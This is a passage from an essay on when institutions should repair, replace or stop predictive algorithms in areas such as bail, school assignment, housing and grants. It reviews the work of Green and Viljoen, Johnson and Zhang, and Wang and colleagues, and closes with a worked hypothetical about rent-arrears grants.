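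In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green and Viljoen (2020) object that computer scientists tend to answer every criticism with another formula, a habit they call *formalist incorporation*. One of their examples is a paper about an algorithm that community resistance had blocked. The paper suggested that the families' "legitimate concerns" could become objectives within the same framework. That approach would have had some merit in Boston, where a larger penalty for changing a school's hours could have made the plan less disruptive, but no penalty could have settled which families should bear the disruption.

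Face recognition is a harder case for repair. After researchers showed that some systems were more accurate on light-skinned men than on dark-skinned women, the main response was to build less biased systems. One such effort targeted homeless people of colour to collect images of their faces. Green and Viljoen argue that a system that recognises everyone equally well can still do harm, and that its technical fairness may make it easier to defend. Someone who objects to surveillance has no reason to want face recognition to be more accurate. Repair works best when people agree on the algorithm's purpose and disagree only about whether it achieves that purpose.

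### Compare it with what it replaces

A false assumption is a reason to drop an algorithm only if the institution has something better to use. Johnson and Zhang (2022) point out in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* that American agencies mostly ration help by *categorical prioritisation* rather than by leaving the choice to staff. Officials choose which facts about people count, cut continuous measures into categories, and decide which categories come first. If a housing office gives priority to incomes below $20,000, a family on $19,900 with savings goes ahead of a family on $20,100 that spends most of it on rent.

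Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding. They found that such rules differ from predictive models in three main ways: whether anyone has formally defined the basis for priority, how much political power affects it, and whether officials or the data determine the rule. In an earlier conference paper, *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy* (2019), they report that housing authorities tend to rank veterans above households that pay over 30% of their income in rent, although helping these households is arguably closer to the purpose of housing assistance. The public can see that veterans have priority without being able to see the reason for it. A model that ranks people by their risk of homelessness might instead reach those whom officials have passed over because of stigma, such as people with drug problems.

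Categories also require paperwork, because agencies want proof that each applicant belongs in one. Johnson and Zhang argue that this paperwork shuts out eligible people who lack the time or knowledge to complete it, while a model might use records the agency already holds. The public doesn't necessarily prefer the older methods either. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked parents about ways to allocate tutoring, and the parents rated an algorithm as fairer than counsellors' choices, parents' requests, fixed rules or a lottery.

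Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, accept that categories can be crude but deny that they must be. Across a range of tasks, formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning, and agencies can test their rules like any other policy. Simple categories also have advantages. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states put health workers and older people near the front. Unlike a ranking by predicted risk of death, this order let people debate the priorities, estimate when their turn would come, and accept a reason other than risk, such as what society owed to nurses.

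*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with those of a model that predicted what defendants would do if released. In one simulation, the model cut failures to appear in court, which the headline figures call "crime", by up to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants. Alternatively, it could cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

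The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases, which gives judges similar mixes of defendants. This let them compare the model with stricter judges using only outcomes that courts had recorded. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 miss court. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail, and five of those ten had missed court. That leaves 80 people released, of whom nine missed court, a quarter fewer than the strict judge's 12.

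A simulation that releases people whom judges jailed depends on the stronger assumption that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit. The simulation also depends on courts carrying out the model's decisions, but judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Utah often overrode their tools. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the model predicts, which is why the researchers examined violent crime and race separately. The simulation's figures are better read as the most a court might gain than as a forecast.

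Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but they warn that wider reforms make it hard to isolate the effect of such tools. California's voters rejected a similar proposal.

Still, critics of the status quo have a strong case. Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the bail study, describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. But counties have options besides the judge and the algorithm. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings. A county that only compares the model with the judge may never try reminders, which is a mild form of the solutionism trap.

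### Change how designers work

Green and Viljoen think the problem starts with how computer scientists learn to reason. Under what they call *algorithmic formalism*, designers regard their work as neutral, consider only what an algorithm can represent, and assume that algorithms suit every problem. Traffic planners, for example, have long used models that treat the amount of driving as fixed. These models predict that wider roads will relieve congestion, but people drive more when roads are wider.

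The paper's remedy comes from American law. From about 1860 to the First World War, lawyers and judges tried to deduce decisions from general principles such as freedom of contract. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with that freedom. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in his dissent, "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." The *legal realists* argued that a principle such as liberty can support several incompatible results, so judges inevitably make policy when they choose one. They wanted lawyers to judge a law by its effects on people. Lawyers kept using legal rules, but they also had new questions to ask about them.

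*Algorithmic realism* would have designers ask similar questions. They would acknowledge the political choices in a project, expect people to respond to the algorithm, and ask whether this particular place needs one. In a set of slides, Green has project teams start by diagnosing the problem and developing possible reforms. They formulate a prediction task only after they have set concrete goals and identified a role for data science. Green's (2026) book, also titled *Algorithmic Realism*, offers data scientists a step-by-step guide.

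The parallel with law is helpful but incomplete. An appellate judge who makes policy usually has to publish reasons, and a higher court or a legislature can often reverse the result. A data scientist who realises they are making policy still has no mandate to do so. Green and Viljoen argue from history and examples, so they do not show that teams trained this way build better systems. They also concede that realism may do little to directly address algorithms that serve discriminatory policies or authoritarian governments. Attention to context has a drawback too. Legal formalists favoured bright-line rules because they left no room for exceptions, and the judges in the Universal Credit case still saw a need for such rules.

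*Value-sensitive design* gives the people affected a larger role. Robertson and colleagues, who used it to study San Francisco's school lottery, describe three kinds of investigation. Designers identify what the people affected consider important, study how those people use the technology, and examine which technical features support or hinder their values. Designers repeat these investigations as they learn more. Ideally, they begin early, but they can also apply the method to a system already in use.

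Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to algorithms. They ask whether the people concerned find an algorithm acceptable, whether it solves the problem, and whether its wider effects are good. Their algorithm, which recruited new editors to Wikipedia communities, was acceptable and helpful, but only the more experienced newcomers contributed more as a result. Consultation before launch would probably not have revealed this, which is a good reason to keep talking to people afterwards, as Robertson and colleagues recommend.

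Engagement cannot settle a real conflict. Researchers in this tradition have struggled when groups held different values, when designers misread values, and when values changed during a project.

### Refuse to decide by prediction

Wang and colleagues take the most radical position. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year marks. The definition excludes Robodebt, which predicted nothing, and patrol software, which chooses places rather than people. The method is appealing because whatever predicts best becomes the policy, which seems to take politics out of the decision.

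The paper makes seven objections to the method. The last column of the table applies them to people who decide without a model.

| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues | Does it count against human judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student who seems likely to drop out may be moving to another city | Yes, but a counsellor can ask the student |
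| The target differs from the goal | COMPAS predicts new arrests, not new crimes | Partly, since judges also learn of new crimes mainly through arrests |
| Training data differ from the cases in use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Yes, since a judge's experience comes from past cases too |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Yes, probably more strongly |
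| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal errors between groups | COMPAS has unequal rates of false alarms for Black and white defendants | Yes, since people's forecasts are also imperfect |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | None of the eight systems in the study seemed to offer satisfactory appeals | Less so, since a person can be asked for reasons |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed younger | Yes, since applicants also rehearse for interviews |

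To test the objections, the researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and chose eight that had serious consequences, were still in use and had enough documentation to examine. These included COMPAS, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the video-interview company HireVue and a Facebook system that predicts suicide risk. For each of the 56 pairs of system and objection, the researchers found either concrete evidence, from earlier work on that system, or partial evidence, from a similar system or their own analysis. They concluded that the objections come from the method itself rather than from careless designers.

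However, Wang and colleagues classify the evidence as concrete in only 22 of the 56 cases, and 12 of those involve COMPAS or the Allegheny tool. All the evidence on Velogica, a life insurance tool, is partial. They reasonably attribute some of the gaps to secretive vendors and a lack of research. The test's lack of a comparison group is a larger problem. If they had applied the same seven objections to eight human decision processes, they might have found evidence in most of those cases too.

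The objection about limits to prediction applies to human judgment as well as to algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms predicted better than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not immediately learn whether they had been right, which is usually the case for judges.

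Wang and colleagues also examine a proposal from *Prediction Policy Problems* to use predicted deaths when allocating hip and knee replacements. Replacing the 10% of recipients with the highest predicted risk of death with lower-risk patients would avert 10,512 operations on people who would soon die, but postpone 38,533 on people who would not. Nearly four in five of the refusals would rest on a wrong prediction, though the operations would go to other patients who are more likely to live long enough to benefit. The better criticism is that the policy stops patients from deciding for themselves whether the risk is worth taking, and people in pain may reasonably differ about that.

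The objection that applies most clearly to algorithms rather than people is that an algorithm's scores are hard to contest. A defendant's lawyer can argue with a judge, but neither may be able to explain why a model with a hundred inputs produced its score. Scale makes this worse, because one vendor's error can affect every court that buys the tool, while different judges make different mistakes.

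Wang and colleagues conclude in the 2023 draft that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", which is less absolute than a ban. Developers would have to answer each objection before using a system, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the milder claim that the concerns cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms. They set a higher bar for governments than for companies, and for burdens such as detention than for opportunities such as a university place. The bar is also higher when the consequences are severe or people cannot go elsewhere. They concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. That brings them closer to Johnson and Zhang than the title suggests, although they consider more alternatives, including simple categories, a lottery among everyone who meets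 a minimum standard, and providing enough of the resource for everyone.

### Who has to make the case

Judging whether a burden of proof has been met requires some agreed questions. Wang and colleagues supply 27 questions. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes another series to help teams record why a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

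Some governments have moved the burden by law or policy. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI that serves as a principal basis for federal decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, and arrange monitoring, human oversight and appeals. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum therefore puts the burden on the agency but lets the agency judge whether it has met it.

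Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. In the same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The ruling makes a credit score that nobody can explain riskier to use, though it does not forbid credit scores.

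### Four questions

The four positions conflict less in particular cases than they seem to when stated generally, because which one fits a case best depends on the answers to the following questions.

| Question | Favours repair | Favours stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Can the institution correct the false assumption? | It knows what is false and can measure the truth | It would need data that nobody can collect |
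| Do people agree on the goal? | They disagree only about how to reach it | Those affected reject the goal itself |
| Can the institution reverse its errors? | Quickly and in full | Errors cost people their liberty, home or children |
| Is there a better alternative? | The other options do worse in a fair test | A simpler rule, or more places, would do as well |

One answer can outweigh the rest, so an institution should not simply add them up. If errors are irreversible and nobody can measure how often they occur, the institution should stop using the algorithm even if it looks accurate. If people dispute the goal, the institution should use the methods of Green and Viljoen or of value-sensitive design before retraining the model. Stopping is easiest when a substitute is ready, as in 2020, when the British government withdrew the calculated exam grades and could use teachers' grades instead.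 An institution can also suspend an algorithm while repairing it, an option that people tend to overlook when they argue about whether to keep or scrap a system.

### An invented case: grants for rent arrears

Suppose a city can pay off the rent arrears of 400 of the 2,000 tenants who apply each year. A model ranks applicants by their chance of receiving a court eviction order, and the top 400 get grants. A housing officer notices that tenants without a written lease make up a quarter of applicants but received only five grants last year. Their landlords seldom go to court and just change the locks instead.

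The city phones past applicants and estimates that one in five would lose their home without a grant, whether or not they have a lease. A grant prevents half of these losses. The city then compares four options.

| Option | Recipients who would otherwise lose their home | Homes saved | Chance of a grant without a lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 140 | 70 | 1% |
| Old rule, families with children first | 88 | 44 | 20% |
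| Model for tenants with leases, and a lottery for 100 grants among the rest | 128 | 64 | 20% |
| Model retrained on who kept their home | 160 | 80 | About 20% |

The false assumption is that a court order is a good proxy for losing a home. To correct it, the city must follow applicants for a year to see who is still housed, so the last row is an optimistic estimate. Until then, the city can choose only among the options in the first three rows.

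Everyone on the city council wants to prevent homelessness, but they disagree about what that requires. The lottery would give tenants without leases the same chance as everyone else, but it would save six fewer homes than the current model, which is better at finding tenants with leases who are in danger of losing their homes. Some councillors will think six homes are too many to lose, while others will think it wrong to exclude a quarter of applicants because their landlords break the law. More data cannot resolve this disagreement, so the council should vote on it rather than leave the decision to the vendor.

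Errors are hard to reverse because a family that loses its home in March gets little from winning an appeal in June. The city therefore needs to hold back some grants for appeals that a caseworker can decide within days.

The old rule would save 20 fewer homes than the model with the lottery. It saves 11 homes for every 100 grants, so the city would need about 180 more grants to make up the difference. Unless the model costs more than those grants, dropping it would be a poor use of money. But a tenants' association tells the council that many people without a lease never apply, because the form asks for a copy of one. No version of the model can rank people who never apply. Changing the form would cost almost nothing and may do more good than retraining the model.

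The city should therefore change the form, adopt the lottery now and retrain the model. It should also commit to returning to the old rule if the retrained model does not save clearly more homes in a fair comparison.

Now suppose the city gives the same scores to landlords, who use them to turn tenants away. The model is as accurate as before, but it now burdens people who may not know it exists. Nobody can find out whether a rejected tenant would have paid the rent, so the city cannot count the model's errors. Landlords can go back to checking references, and the city should stop sharing the scores immediately.
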